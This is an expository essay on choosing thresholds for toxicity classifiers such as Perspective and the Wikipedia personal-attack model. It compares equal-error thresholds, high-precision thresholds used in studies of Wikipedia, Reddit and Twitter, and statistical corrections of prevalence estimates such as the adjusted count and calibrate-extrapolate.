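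Wulczyn and colleagues applied the threshold to 2.2 million comments from 2015 and reported an attack prevalence of 0.8%, or roughly 18,000 comments. If the precision of 0.63 held that year, about 6,600 of these were not attacks. The 0.8% is still a fair estimate if the classifier also missed about 6,600 attacks.

### The check on held-out comments

The equal-error threshold makes the classifier's total match the crowd workers' total in the sample used to set it, so the method has to be tested on other comments. Wulczyn and colleagues set a threshold on their development set and used it to flag comments in the test set, which they had not used to train the classifier or choose the threshold. The classifier's estimate of the attack rate fell inside the 95% confidence interval around the rate from the crowd workers' labels.

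The test was not very demanding, because attacks are so rare. If the 3:1:1 split divided the random sample of 37,611 comments in the same proportions, the test set held about 7,500 comments, of which about 70 were attacks at a prevalence of 0.9%. The standard formula for sampling error gives an interval from about 0.7% to 1.1%, so a classifier that overcounted or undercounted attacks by a fifth would have passed.

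A stricter check would compare the classifier with the workers comment by comment and count only the disagreements. With precision and recall at 0.63, the test set should contain about 25 false positives and 25 false negatives. If the errors occur independently, chance could easily make one kind outnumber the other by 14, which is again a fifth of the total. The test set was too small to show that the errors cancel more closely than that.

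The agreement is also weak evidence of how well the classifier recognises attacks. If the researchers had replaced its scores with random numbers, the equal-error threshold would still have flagged 0.9% of the development set and about 0.9% of the test set. The random numbers would probably have passed the check while catching about one attack in a hundred. They would fail only on groups of comments whose true attack rates differ, and Wulczyn and colleagues ran a separate check on such groups.

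For the rest of their analysis, the team reset the threshold using the development and test sets combined, which gave 0.425. This used about twice as many attacks, roughly 135, but left no unseen comments to test the new threshold on. By the same reasoning as before, the combined set should contain about 50 errors of each kind. Sampling error in the choice of threshold could therefore make the total for the whole corpus about 15% too high or too low.

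The workers' labels on the full random sample are at least as good a guide to the overall prevalence of attacks as the classifier at the equal-error threshold, since they estimate it to within about 11% and don't depend on errors cancelling out.

Yeste and Rosso provide a stronger test on a different subject. They counted appeals to 19 human values, such as security and achievement, in news articles and party manifestos. They set a threshold for each value on one set of labelled sentences, then applied the thresholds to 14,569 others, in which experts had found about 8,500 appeals. All four systems they tested produced totals within 1% of the experts' total, although they classified individual sentences poorly. With the default threshold of 0.5, the main system found 39% too few appeals.

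The method also worked with little labelled text: the total was typically off by 4.4% when thresholds were set on only 50 annotated documents. Yeste and Rosso attribute the good totals to the close resemblance between the test text and the labelled text. They also found that the labelled sample alone, with no classifier, did almost as well, with an average error of 0.27 percentage points per value, compared with 0.21 for the classifier. This fits the calculation for Wikipedia, where the classifier adds little to the overall figure.

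### The equal error rate in biometrics

The equal-error threshold is easily confused with the *equal error rate*, a standard measure in biometrics, which recognises people by features such as fingerprints and faces. A biometric system can err by rejecting the right person or accepting the wrong one. *Unknown Presentation Attack Detection against Rational Attackers* (2020) defines the equal error rate as the error rate at the setting where the percentage of missed detections equals the percentage of false alarms.

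The two percentages have different denominators. NIST, the US standards institute, explains that when it tests recognition software, it divides the scores into those from comparisons of the same person and those from comparisons of different people. Each set gives one error rate. Doubling the number of comparisons between different people would leave both rates essentially unchanged, so the balance between them doesn't depend on how common impostors are. This suits the maker of a phone lock, who can't know how many strangers will try to open the phone.

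A threshold that makes the two error rates equal doesn't suit a count of rare events. If a classifier misses 10% of attacks and flags 10% of harmless comments, the false alarms far outnumber the missed attacks, because harmless comments are much more common. Wulczyn and colleagues don't report an equal error rate for their classifier, so the 10% is an assumption. It is plausible because an AUC of 96.59 corresponds to about 10% if the scores of attacks and of harmless comments follow bell curves of equal width. For the same 100,000 comments, the two settings compare as follows.

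| | Equal-error threshold | Equal error rate, assumed to be 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks caught | 573 | 819 |
| Attacks missed | 337 | 91 |
| False alarms | 337 | 9,909 |
| Comments flagged | 910 | 10,728 |
| Flagged share | 0.9% | 10.7% |
| Precision | 0.63 | 0.08 |

Setting the threshold so that the false-positive and false-negative rates are equal catches many more attacks than setting it so that the numbers of false positives and false negatives are equal, but the classifier then flags almost twelve times as many comments as there are attacks. The two thresholds coincide only when half of all comments are attacks, because equal rates then produce equal numbers of errors.

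Hua and colleagues say they used the "equal error rate threshold". They evidently mean the equal-error threshold, because they describe it as the 2017 method, in which the two kinds of error offset each other. Their figures support this reading. A recall of 84% means that the classifier missed 16% of the toxic comments. If it had also flagged 16% of the harmless ones, its precision could have been 86% only if about 54% of the comments were toxic. A reader who took the phrase literally and equalized the error rates on ordinary talk pages would get a count of toxic comments many times too high.

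### The claim that the threshold also maximises F1

Wulczyn and colleagues add in a footnote that their threshold also gives the highest F1 score. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, a common single measure of a classifier's quality. It can be written as

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

which is twice the number of attacks caught, divided by the number of flags plus the number of attacks. If the claim were true, a researcher could tune a classifier for F1, as many do by habit, and get a correct count as a by-product.

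Their reason is that their precision only rises and their recall only falls as the threshold goes up, so the two meet at one point. At that point, the lower of the two measures is as high as it can be, because moving the threshold either way reduces one of them or leaves it unchanged. But F1 is an average, so a large gain in one measure can outweigh a small loss in the other.

As a counterexample, suppose that there are 10 attacks, and that the classifier flags 10 comments and catches 6 of the attacks. Precision, recall and F1 are all 0.60. At a lower threshold, it flags 20 comments and catches all 10 attacks. Precision falls to 0.50 and recall rises to 1, consistent with the footnote's assumption, but F1 rises to 0.67 even though the classifier now flags twice as many comments as there are attacks. For the Wikipedia classifier, with precision and recall both at 0.63, the footnote's reasoning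 allows an F1 as high as 0.77 at some other threshold.

Suppose a researcher lowers the threshold just enough to flag one more comment, which has a probability *m* of being an attack. The numerator of the F1 formula grows by 2*m* on average and the denominator by 1, so F1 improves if 2*m* is greater than the current F1. The researcher should therefore keep flagging more comments until *m* falls to half of F1. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) proves formally that if the scores are calibrated, so that each equals the probability that the comment is an attack, the best threshold for F1 is half the best F1.

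The footnote is right only if a comment that scores 0.425 has a probability of about 0.315 of being an attack. If the scores were calibrated to the probability of an attack, that probability would be 0.425, and lowering the threshold would improve F1. But this model's scores estimate the share of workers who would call a comment an attack. If ten workers each had a 42.5% chance of doing so, at least six of them would do so about 21% of the time, and raising the threshold to about 0.475 would improve F1. The published figures don't show which description is closer to the truth, but neither gives a reason to expect the best F1 at exactly 0.425.

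The difference between the best F1 and the F1 at the break-even point is often small. Sumpter compared them for two kinds of classifier on each of two standard datasets.

| Data and classifier | F1 at the break-even point | Best F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Census income, logistic regression | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Census income, gradient boosting | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Mammograms, logistic regression | 0.56 | 0.60 |
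| Mammograms, gradient boosting | 0.65 | 0.69 |

The best F1 is higher in all four cases, so the footnote is wrong as a general rule. The gap is larger for the mammograms, where 2.3% of the regions contain the calcium deposits that the classifier is meant to detect, than for the census data, where 24% of people have a high income. Two datasets are too few to show that rarity causes the gap.

Thresholds with nearly the same F1 can give very different counts. In Yeste and Rosso's study, the threshold tuned for F1 gave their main system an average F1 of 0.335 and overcounted appeals to values by 28%. The prevalence-matched thresholds gave an average F1 of 0.336 and overcounted by 1%. For the other systems, the thresholds tuned for F1 gave overcounts of between 24% and 53%. They explain that F1 ignores the sentences a classifier correctly leaves unlabelled, so tuning for F1 favours a low threshold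 when a value is rare.

The footnote's mistake does not affect the estimate of personal attacks, because Wulczyn and colleagues chose their threshold by balancing precision and recall directly. It matters to anyone who relies on the footnote and tunes for F1, expecting false positives and false negatives to cancel.

### The same choice on Twitter

Other researchers have balanced precision and recall to set a threshold for Perspective scores. Saveski, Roy and Roy (2021), in *The Structure of Toxic Conversations on Twitter*, collected 58.5 million tweets from conversations around five US news outlets and candidates in the 2018 midterm elections. Three crowd workers judged each of 3,000 tweets drawn at random from the first five months of the news conversations, and the majority decided the label. The team used 600 of these tweets to choose a threshold of 0.531, which gave an accuracy of 0.82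 and an F1 of 0.63 on the rest.

The F1 happens to match the Wikipedia figure, but the two collections are very different. The classifier mislabeled 18% of the tweets, compared with 0.7% of comments for the Wikipedia classifier. The average of the prevalence and the flagged share equals the error rate divided by 2(1 − F1), which for the tweets is 0.18 / 0.74, or about 24%. Roughly a quarter of the tweets were therefore toxic by the workers' judgment, compared with fewer than one in a hundred Wikipedia comments.

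Setting the threshold took far fewer labels because toxic tweets were so common. The 600 tweets would have included about 145 toxic ones, slightly more than the number of attacks in the 15,000 random comments that Wulczyn and colleagues used for their final threshold.

Saveski and colleagues don't report precision and recall separately for the test tweets, so we can't tell from their figures whether the errors cancelled there. However, they repeated their analyses with thresholds of 0.6 and 0.7 and found the same patterns. For example, most toxic tweets still came from a large number of mildly or moderately toxic users. Such a pattern can hold at a higher threshold even though fewer tweets count as toxic.

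## The argument for a high threshold

Balancing the two kinds of error suits a researcher who wants to count attacks, but it causes a problem for one who wants to study their effects on people. To find out whether editors contribute less after an insult, the researcher compares editors who received a flagged comment with editors who received an unflagged one. At the equal-error threshold of the 2017 study, more than a third of the flagged comments were not attacks. Supporters of a high threshold would rather miss most attacks than include that many harmless comments in the group they study.

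### Why a missed attack does less damage than a false alarm

Suppose an attack costs the person who receives it *d* days of editing on average, and a harmless comment costs nothing. Let *q* be the share of flagged editors who really received an attack, and *m* the share of unflagged editors who received one that the classifier missed. The flagged group loses *qd* days on average and the comparison group loses *md*, so the researcher measures

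estimated loss = (*q* − *m*) × *d*.

Every false alarm lowers *q*. Missed attacks raise *m*, but *m* can hardly exceed the share of editors who were attacked, which is small when attacks are rare. If each of the 10,000 comments in the invented set went to a different editor, a threshold of 0.4, where the errors balance, gives a *q* of 0.60 and an *m* of 0.004. The researcher would then measure about 60% of the true loss. At 0.8, *q* is 0.90 and *m* is 0.006, so the researcher would measure 89% of the loss, even though the classifier misses 64 of the 100 attacks.

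The higher threshold leaves 40 flagged editors instead of 100, so the estimate is noisier. The extra noise matters little on English Wikipedia but more on a small edition. The formula also holds only if the classifier's errors are unrelated to how active the editors would otherwise have been.

### Lost days on six Wikipedias

Smirnov and colleagues chose a high threshold for their study of lost editing days, which covers 20 years of user talk page comments in the English, German, French, Spanish, Italian and Russian editions. They left out comments by registered bots, comments editors wrote on their own pages, and the pages of unregistered users, since several people can share an IP address. They counted a comment as toxic if it scored at least 0.8 on any of six Perspective attributes: toxicity, severe toxicity, identity attack, insult, profanity and threat. This rule is looser than requiring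 0.8 on the toxicity attribute, because a comment can qualify through profanity alone.

For each editor who had received a toxic comment, the team picked one such comment at random and compared the editor's active days (days with at least one edit) in the 100 days before and after it. Activity might have dropped anyway, so they did the same for editors who had received only non-toxic comments. Busy editors receive more comments of every kind, so the team weighted the choice of comparison editors by their number of contributions to make the two groups equally active beforehand. The loss is the drop in active days in the first group minus the drop in the second.

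| Edition | Comments (millions) | Editors with a toxic comment | Editors in the estimate | Active days lost per editor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 37.3 | 80,307 | 36,332 | 1.21 |
| German | 8.0 | 19,543 | 10,346 | 0.55 |
| French | 3.8 | 4,282 | 2,239 | 1.85 |
| Spanish | 3.0 | 5,972 | 2,446 | 0.56 |
| Italian | 2.8 | 7,666 | 3,567 | 0.34 |
| Russian | 2.4 | 1,687 | 1,134 | 1.22 |

All six losses are statistically significant, the Italian one least clearly (P = 0.023). The English total of 265 human-years covers all 80,307 editors counted as attacked, so it assumes that those left out of the loss estimate lost as much as those in it. The total is less sensitive to false alarms than either the number of attacked editors or the average loss per editor. Both depend on the same flags, and random false alarms lower the average loss by about the same factor as they raise the number of editors.

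The team also found that 47% of users on English Wikipedia leave after their first contribution, and that the risk of leaving falls to 0.7% after 100 contributions. Users in all six editions were more likely to leave after receiving a toxic comment. Newcomers who received one after their first or second contribution were 1.8 times less likely to continue contributing.

The numbers in the table's last two columns are the same in the journal article and in the preprint, *Toxic comments reduce the activity of volunteer editors on Wikipedia* (Smirnov, Oprea and Strohmaier, 2023). The journal article is worded more carefully. In its title, toxic comments "are associated with reduced activity", and its abstract drops the statement that they lead to a loss. Smirnov and colleagues also warn there against comparing the language editions, because the same threshold may mean different things in different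 languages. For example, Nogara and colleagues found that Perspective rates German text as more toxic than it should, which would add false alarms to the German group and shrink its estimated loss.

### A simulation of the two errors

The journal version adds a test of the argument for precision. Smirnov and colleagues repeatedly sampled 100,000 English editors with their real activity histories and split them into an attacked group and a comparison group. They deleted one active day from each editor in the attacked group, so the true effect was exactly one day. They then moved some editors into the wrong group and measured the effect again. In one version the groups were equal in size, and in a more realistic one the attacked group was 1% as large as the comparison group.

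Misclassification generally made the effect look smaller than it was, but missed attacks in the realistic version made the estimate noisier and hardly biased it. The formula above gives the same result. With about 990 attacked editors and 99,010 others, wrongly counting 1% of the others as attacked would double the size of the attacked group and halve the estimate. Counting half of the attacked editors as not attacked would leave the estimate at about 0.995 of a day.

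### The sweep on Reddit

The threshold of 0.8 came from the idea that eight in ten raters would object to a comment with that score, an interpretation that other researchers dispute. Kumar, Hancock and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Behaviors of Toxic Accounts on Reddit*, instead chose a threshold by testing. They collected 2.2 billion comments from January 2020 to June 2021 to study the accounts that post toxic ones. They explicitly favoured precision over recall because they wanted to study behaviour they could confidently call toxic and didn't need to find all of it.

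The team tested on 16,000 Reddit comments, each rated by five people on a five-point scale. A comment counted as toxic if its median rating was "moderately toxic" or higher. They tried each Perspective attribute at thresholds 0.01 apart and looked for the best precision. The recall in the last column is calculated from their precision and F1.

| Attribute, at a threshold of 0.9 | Precision | F1 | Implied recall |
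|---|---|---|---|
| Severe toxicity | 0.75 | 0.02 | 1% |
| Identity attack | 0.62 | 0.02 | 1% |
| Insult | 0.53 | 0.11 | 6% |
| Toxicity | 0.51 | 0.24 | 16% |
| Threat | 0.43 | 0.06 | 3% |

Only severe toxicity reached a precision the team found acceptable, but it missed about 99 in 100 toxic comments. The precision of 0.75 is also based on few comments. If about a fifth of the 16,000 comments were toxic, as the published figures imply for the larger collection they came from, the classifier flagged only about 50, so the sampling error is around 12 percentage points either way. Choosing the best of hundreds of combinations tends to overstate the precision of the one chosen.

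The team therefore checked the result on fresh comments. They called an account abusive if it had ever posted a comment that scored above 0.9 for severe toxicity, and 929,000 accounts met this definition. Two expert raters then judged 200 comments from these accounts and 200 from other accounts at each of four thresholds.

| Severe toxicity threshold | Precision, abusive accounts | Precision, other accounts | Abusive accounts' comments above the threshold, as a share of all comments |
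|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.19 | 3.9% |
| 0.7 | 0.68 | 0.22 | 1.7% |
| 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.29 | 0.8% |
| 0.9 | 0.79 | none above 0.9, by definition | 0.09% |

A threshold of 0.9 left only 1.7 million comments, so the team chose 0.8 for the abusive accounts and ignored everyone else's comments, which left 14 million. At 0.8, precision was 0.72 in one group and 0.29 in the other, so the same threshold can give different precision in different groups.

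### What a high threshold gives up

At a high threshold, the flagged share no longer estimates prevalence. The preprint of the Reddit study, *Understanding Longitudinal Behaviors of Toxic Accounts on Reddit* (Kumar, Hancock and colleagues, 2022), acknowledges that its strict threshold will underestimate the volume of toxic comments. Yet it reports that 0.8% of all comments on Reddit are toxic, which is the share that the chosen rule flagged. The published precisions suggest a much higher figure. If 56% of the abusive accounts' comments above 0.5 were toxic, those toxic comments made up about 2.2% of all comments, not counting any from other accounts or with lower scores. The 0.8% is close to the 0.9% that Wulczyn and colleagues found on Wikipedia, but the two numbers measure different things.

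A high threshold also misses whole types of attack. In one sample comment in the Smirnov preprint, with a toxicity score of 0.62, the writer calls the recipient a hypocrite whose only motive is to troll. In another, at 0.72, the writer claims to know "how to work the system" and threatens to force the recipient out. This comes close to threatening to have someone banned for disagreeing, which Wikipedia's guidelines treat as a personal attack. Unless these comments scored higher on another attribute, the study counted them as non-toxic, and their recipients could have ended up in the comparison group. The simulation showed that this would barely change the estimate. But the estimate then applies to conspicuous abuse, mostly with strong language, and a researcher can't assume that a calmly worded threat has the same effect.

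### Why precision is still not assured

Raising the threshold lowers the false-positive rate, but in a large enough collection even a tiny rate produces many false alarms. If one harmless comment in a thousand scored 0.8 or more on any of the six attributes, 37.3 million English comments would produce about 37,000 false alarms. That assumed rate is less than a third of the 0.34% that Wulczyn and colleagues measured for their own model at its lower threshold.

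The flagged comments went to 80,307 editors, most of whom received only one. If each false alarm reached a different editor, 46% of the "attacked" editors would have received nothing toxic. By the formula above, the true loss would then be a little over two days rather than 1.2. Nine in ten of these editors would have received a real attack only if the false-positive rate were below about one in 4,600. Labelling a random sample is a poor way to check that, because a researcher would have to label about 14,000 harmless comments and find no false alarms to be reasonably sure.

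The available evidence from other sites suggests that precision is low even at high scores. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), the source of the labelled Reddit comments, also covered Twitter and the forum 4chan. Raters judged only 37% of comments with a toxicity score between 0.8 and 0.9 to be toxic, and only 51% of those above 0.9. The researchers also examined 100 comments that Perspective had scored far higher than people did, and 82 contained profanity that the raters didn't mind. "Holy shit, you are perfect!" scored 0.83, and every rater found it not at all toxic. Under the Wikipedia study's rule, an editor who received that compliment would count as a victim of toxicity. Friendly swearing may be rarer on talk pages than on 4chan, but attacks are rarer too, so precision there could be higher or lower.

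Smirnov and colleagues' preprint reports an AUC of 0.97 for the English toxicity attribute, but it doesn't report precision for talk page comments, which can't be calculated from an AUC. Kumar and colleagues' check takes much less work than labelling a random sample. Having people read 200 flagged comments gives the precision to within about seven percentage points.

### What trying many thresholds can rule out

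Smirnov and colleagues concede that 0.8 "can be considered arbitrary", so they repeated the English analysis at thresholds from 0.2 to 0.9. At each threshold they also varied how many of the previous 100 days an editor had to have been active, from a minimum of 0 to a minimum of 50. The loss was typically between half a day and two days, and it differed significantly from zero at every threshold above 0.3. This is good evidence that the finding doesn't depend on the choice of 0.8 or on editors who made a few edits and left.

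Similar results at several thresholds are weaker evidence than separate confirmations would be, because the groups of comments overlap. Every comment that scores above 0.9 also scores above 0.8 and 0.5, and one family of models scored them all.

The estimated loss grew as the threshold rose. Smirnov and colleagues expected this because they take higher scores to mean more severe toxicity, but a rise in precision would produce the same pattern. If precision went from 0.5 to 0.8, the estimate would grow by about 60% even if every attack did the same harm. Telling the two explanations apart requires labels that show how precision changed with the threshold.

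The simulation also cannot detect mistakes that are related to the outcome. It moved editors between groups at random, and random mistakes in a simple comparison of two groups shrink the effect. In *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023) call it a misconception that misclassification always shrinks effects. They used Perspective to score 448,000 comments from news sites that people had labelled for toxicity. Perspective did well by the usual measures, with an accuracy of 92% and an F1 of 0.79, but it wrongly flagged comments more often when they mentioned a racial or ethnic identity. In a statistical model that also included identity, comments with more likes were slightly less toxic when Perspective measured toxicity, but the human labels showed no such relationship.

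Something similar could happen on talk pages if Perspective often flags blunt but legitimate warnings to vandals. Administrators block many vandals soon after such warnings, and blocked accounts can't edit, so their activity would fall for reasons unrelated to toxicity. Matching accounts on earlier activity wouldn't correct for this, and neither would raising the threshold if the bluntest warnings scored highest. The estimated loss would then be too large at every threshold in the sweep.

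## The argument for correcting the count

An equal-error threshold gives an accurate total for collections that resemble the labelled sample, while a high threshold doesn't give one at all. Other researchers measure how often the classifier errs and use those error rates to estimate the prevalence from the flagged share, because they don't expect any threshold to make the flagged share itself accurate. Forman (2005), in *Counting Positives Accurately Despite Inaccurate Classification*, calls it "ill-conceived" to set a threshold that balances false positives and false negatives, because the balance depends on how common the positives are, which can change between collections.

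The invented set of 10,000 comments contains 100 attacks, and at a threshold of 0.4 the classifier misses 40 of them and wrongly flags 40 harmless comments. Suppose a second set of 10,000 comments contains 300 attacks, and the classifier still catches 60% of attacks and flags 0.40% of harmless comments. It then misses 120 attacks and wrongly flags 39 harmless comments. In total it flags 219 comments, or 2.2%, which is more than a quarter below the true share of 3%.

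### The formula and its inversion

Adding up the correct and wrong flags, with *p* for prevalence, *r* for recall and *f* for the false-positive rate as before, gives

flagged share = *r* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*).

Collecting the terms in *p* gives *f* + *p*(*r* − *f*). The flagged share therefore equals *f* when there are no attacks and rises in a straight line as they become more common. Solving for *p* gives

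*p* = (flagged share − *f*) / (*r* − *f*).

In the second collection, this is (0.0219 − 0.0040) / (0.60 − 0.0040), or 3.0%, which is the true prevalence.

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, which also miss some cases and raise false alarms. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) reviews its use in epidemiology, where recall is called sensitivity and 1 − *f* is called specificity. Forman derived the same formula for classifiers and called the result the *adjusted count*.

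The formula also gives the only prevalence at which an uncorrected count is right, *f* / (1 − *r* + *f*). For the invented classifier, this is 0.0040 / 0.4040, or about 1%. The flagged share is too high below this prevalence and too low above it, as Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, which estimates the share of Pinterest views that go to content that breaks the site's rules.

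Forman compared the raw count with the adjusted count on 21 text-sorting tasks, varying the share of positives in the test sets from 5% to 95%. The raw count was accurate only near one particular share, and more training data didn't help. The adjusted count followed the true share well with 200 positive training examples but poorly with 10. These tests favour the adjusted count, though, because Forman varied the share by removing positives or negatives at random. This leaves recall and the false-positive rate unchanged apart from chance, as the formula assumes. The lowest share tested was also more than five times the rate of attacks on Wikipedia.

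### When the flagged share is close to the false-positive rate

Suppose a third invented collection of 10,000 comments contains no attacks. The classifier would flag about 40 of them on average, but by chance it might flag 30. The flagged share would then be 0.30%, and the formula would give a prevalence of −0.17%.

A bigger problem is that researchers have to estimate the false-positive rate from harmless comments that people have labelled. With 1,000 such comments and a true rate of 0.40%, they should expect four false alarms but could easily see any number from one to eight. In the original invented set, where the prevalence and the flagged share are both 1%, one false alarm would give a corrected estimate of 1.5% and eight would give 0.3%. A mistake about recall has much less effect. Using 0.50 instead of 0.60 would change the estimate from 1.0% to 1.2%.

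A classifier that raises no false alarms in a test can still raise many on a larger collection. *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* tested a large language model with 120 billion parameters on 898 conversations that people had already labelled. The model missed half of the toxic conversations but raised no false alarms among the 696 harmless ones. By the usual rule of thumb (three divided by the sample size), its true false-positive rate could still be as high as 0.43%. Across the study's full collection of 124,757 conversations, that rate would produce more than 500 false alarms, over half the number of toxic conversations the study eventually found.

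Edwards and colleagues give the example of a survey in East Africa in which 225 pregnant participants took a rapid HIV test and 12, or 5.3%, tested positive. A separate study of such a test, on 221 infected and 32 uninfected people, found a recall of 0.941 and one false alarm, a false-positive rate of 3.1%. Correcting for these error rates gives a prevalence of 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the usual 95% interval runs from below zero to almost 10%. About four-fifths of the variance comes from having only 32 uninfected people in the validation study.

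Forman sets negative estimates to zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used an LLM to judge whether pairs of comments from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar, does the same whenever the flagged share falls below the LLM's false-positive rate of 3.2%. Zero is at least a possible prevalence, but a reader can't tell whether it replaced a negative estimate or reflects real evidence that the prevalence is close to zero. Averages over many such estimates are also too high, because this removes only the errors on the low side. When nothing is flagged, the formula gives zero or less whatever the true prevalence is. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), an automated check on AI agents that carry out transactions flagged nothing in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23 defects.

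Dobi and colleagues report the uncorrected figure when the false-positive rate is small, and correct it once the rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence. The 2017 Wikipedia classifier is well past that point, because its false-positive rate is more than a third of the share of comments it flags. Dobi and colleagues also plan their checks around the number of harmless items that people label, because that number determines how precisely they can estimate the false-positive rate.

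The denominator, *r* − *f*, which statisticians call Youden's J, can also cause trouble. J is zero for a classifier that does no better than chance. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends reporting J before trusting a corrected figure, because the variance of the correction grows with 1/J². This is good advice when positives are common, but when they are rare, a high J isn't enough to make the corrected figure reliable. For the invented classifier, a false-positive rate of 0.1% gives a J of 0.599 and a rate of 0.8% gives 0.592, yet the corrected estimates differ by a factor of more than four.

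### Calibrating and extrapolating

Wu and Resnick (2024), in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, divide the work into two steps. In the calibration step, the researcher runs the classifier on a whole collection, the *base*, and has people label a small sample of it. The labels give a calibration curve, which shows the share of comments at each score that people judge to be attacks. This share is the calibrated probability for that score. Multiplying it by the number of comments at that score, then adding the results for all scores, gives the estimated number of attacks. The estimated prevalence is therefore the average calibrated probability of the comments in the base.

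The researcher may sample by score, for example by taking 200 comments from each tenth of the scale to cover the rare high scores well. This doesn't distort the curve, because the choice within each band is random. But it overrepresents high-scoring comments, both attacks and non-attacks, so the researcher has to calculate recall and the false-positive rate from the reconstructed totals for the whole collection, not directly from the sample.

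In the extrapolation step, the researcher runs the same classifier on a new collection, the *target*, without collecting new labels. The researcher must assume that some property of the base also holds in the target, and Wu and Resnick describe two possibilities.

Under *stable error rates*, attacks have the same distribution of scores in both collections, and so do harmless comments. Recall and the false-positive rate are then the same at every threshold, as the adjusted count requires. Wu and Resnick use a related method, the mixture model, which finds the prevalence at which a mix of the two distributions best matches the target's scores. Under a *stable calibration curve*, a comment with a given score is as likely to be an attack in the target as in the base. The researcher then averages the calibrated probabilities as before.

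When prevalence changes, an imperfect classifier's error rates and the shares of attacks among its flagged and unflagged comments can't all stay the same. In the first invented set, 60% of flagged comments and 0.40% of unflagged ones are attacks. If these shares hold in the second collection, its 219 flagged comments contain 131 attacks and the other 9,781 contain about 40, a prevalence of 1.7%. With the same classifier output, assuming stable error rates gave 3.0%, and the raw count gave 2.2%.

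Wu and Resnick suggest considering causes when choosing between stable error rates and a stable calibration curve. A disease causes symptoms, so a test should give similar results for patients with the disease wherever they live, which makes stable error rates plausible. With toxic comments, the words cause readers to judge the comment toxic, so the same words should draw the same judgment anywhere. That favours a stable calibration curve but doesn't guarantee it, because different kinds of comments can share a score. If friendly swearing and veiled insults both scored 0.6, the share of attacks at 0.6 would be lower on a site with more friendly swearing. Personal attacks also fit the disease model to some extent, since a writer may decide to attack someone and then choose the words.

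### Simulations in which the truth is known

Wu and Resnick simulated collections of 20,000 items with known labels, calibrated on up to 2,000 of them, and extrapolated to a second collection of the same size. They kept error rates stable in some simulations and the calibration curve stable in others, and ran both kinds with a strong and a weak classifier.

| What is really stable | Classifier | True prevalence in the base | True prevalence in the target | Estimate assuming stable error rates | Estimate assuming a stable calibration curve |
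|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rates | Strong | 20.0% | 60.0% | 60.2% | 52.6% |
| Error rates | Weak | 20.0% | 60.0% | 60.5% | 23.9% |
| Calibration curve | Strong | 23.1% | 59.7% | 63.1% | 58.2% |
| Calibration curve | Weak | 31.2% | 33.4% | 98.0% | 33.3% |

Every estimate made with the right assumption was within two percentage points of the truth, even for the weak classifiers. The wrong assumption put the strong classifiers off by 3 to 7 points and the weak ones off by 36 and 65.

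In the last row, the classifier barely separates the two classes. Its settings imply that the probability of a positive rises only from about 27% at a score of 0 to 38% at a score of 1. Scores were much higher in the target than in the base, but they were only weakly related to the labels, so the true prevalence hardly changed. If error rates are assumed to be stable, only a huge increase in positives can account for such a rise in scores, and the method that makes this assumption gave an estimate of 98%. In the second row, the estimate based on the calibration curve was instead too low, staying near the old prevalence while the true share tripled.

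The confidence intervals did not reveal the problem, because they account for sampling error but not for the possibility that the assumption is wrong. The interval around 98.0% was 91.8% to 100%, and the one around 23.9% was 22.6% to 25.7%. The lowest true prevalence in these simulations was 20%, so they don't show how the methods compare when positives are as rare as attacks on Wikipedia.

### Toxic comments on YouTube, Twitter/X and Reddit

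Wu and Resnick then used Perspective API to estimate how many comments on news stories were toxic in each week of 2022. They found 15,564 stories with at least ten comments on each of the three platforms, and sampled the same number of comments per story from each so that a controversial story wouldn't count more on one site than on another. For calibration they used comments from August 2021, about 1,150 per platform, each labelled by five crowd workers using Jigsaw's definition of toxicity.

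They estimated that 12.93% of comments were toxic on YouTube, 9.39% on Twitter/X and 7.75% on Reddit. Reddit's figure may be lower partly because the collection left out comments that its moderators had removed. On all three platforms, Perspective's scores were higher than the share of comments that the workers called toxic, so averaging the raw scores gave estimates that were far too high. The curves also differed slightly, and a comment that scored 0.5 was more likely to be toxic on YouTube than on the other two platforms.

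The choice of assumption mattered much more than sampling error. In late 2022, Twitter/X was less toxic than Reddit if we assume the error rates were stable, but more toxic if we assume the calibration curve was stable.

A change to Perspective in May 2022 provided some evidence about which assumption was better. The service began to return much lower scores for many comments, and Wu and Resnick fitted a new calibration curve for it using the same labelled comments. Estimates that assumed stable error rates still dropped sharply at the changeover, while those based on the calibration curve moved only a little, up on two platforms and down on the third. People's behaviour is unlikely to have changed suddenly and lastingly in those same weeks, so Wu and Resnick consider a stable calibration curve the better assumption for toxicity. But they had no labels from 2022 to compare with either estimate,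 and two versions of one service are not independent classifiers. As a stronger test, they suggest labelling a second sample from one of the target collections to see which property stayed the same. *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (2026) describes a routine version of this in industry, where engineers calibrate a model's scores once, reuse that calibration across experiments, and audit the results against fresh labels from an LLM.

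Yeste and Rosso had the labels to make such a comparison in their study of appeals to human values. Both assumptions failed when they compared party manifestos with news articles. Adjusting counts for the classifier's error rates made the differences between the two 2.6 to 3.9 times too large, and averaging calibrated probabilities made them a third too small. The error rates differed between the two kinds of text. For the value of concern for others' welfare, the classifier wrongly flagged 8.1% of manifesto sentences but only 2.8% of news sentences.

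### One collection needs only a labelled sample

Wu and Resnick say that a ready-made classifier is "of limited use" for a single prevalence estimate from a single collection. If positives and negatives are roughly balanced, they recommend labelling a random sample and reporting the share of positives in it.

Estimating the prevalence of a rare class takes many labels. Forman calculates that estimating a prevalence of 4% to within one percentage point takes about 1,500 labels. By the same calculation, estimating a prevalence of 0.9% to within a quarter of its value takes about 6,800. When classes are unbalanced, Wu and Resnick therefore recommend using the classifier to choose which comments people label, and using only those labels to determine what counts as an attack.

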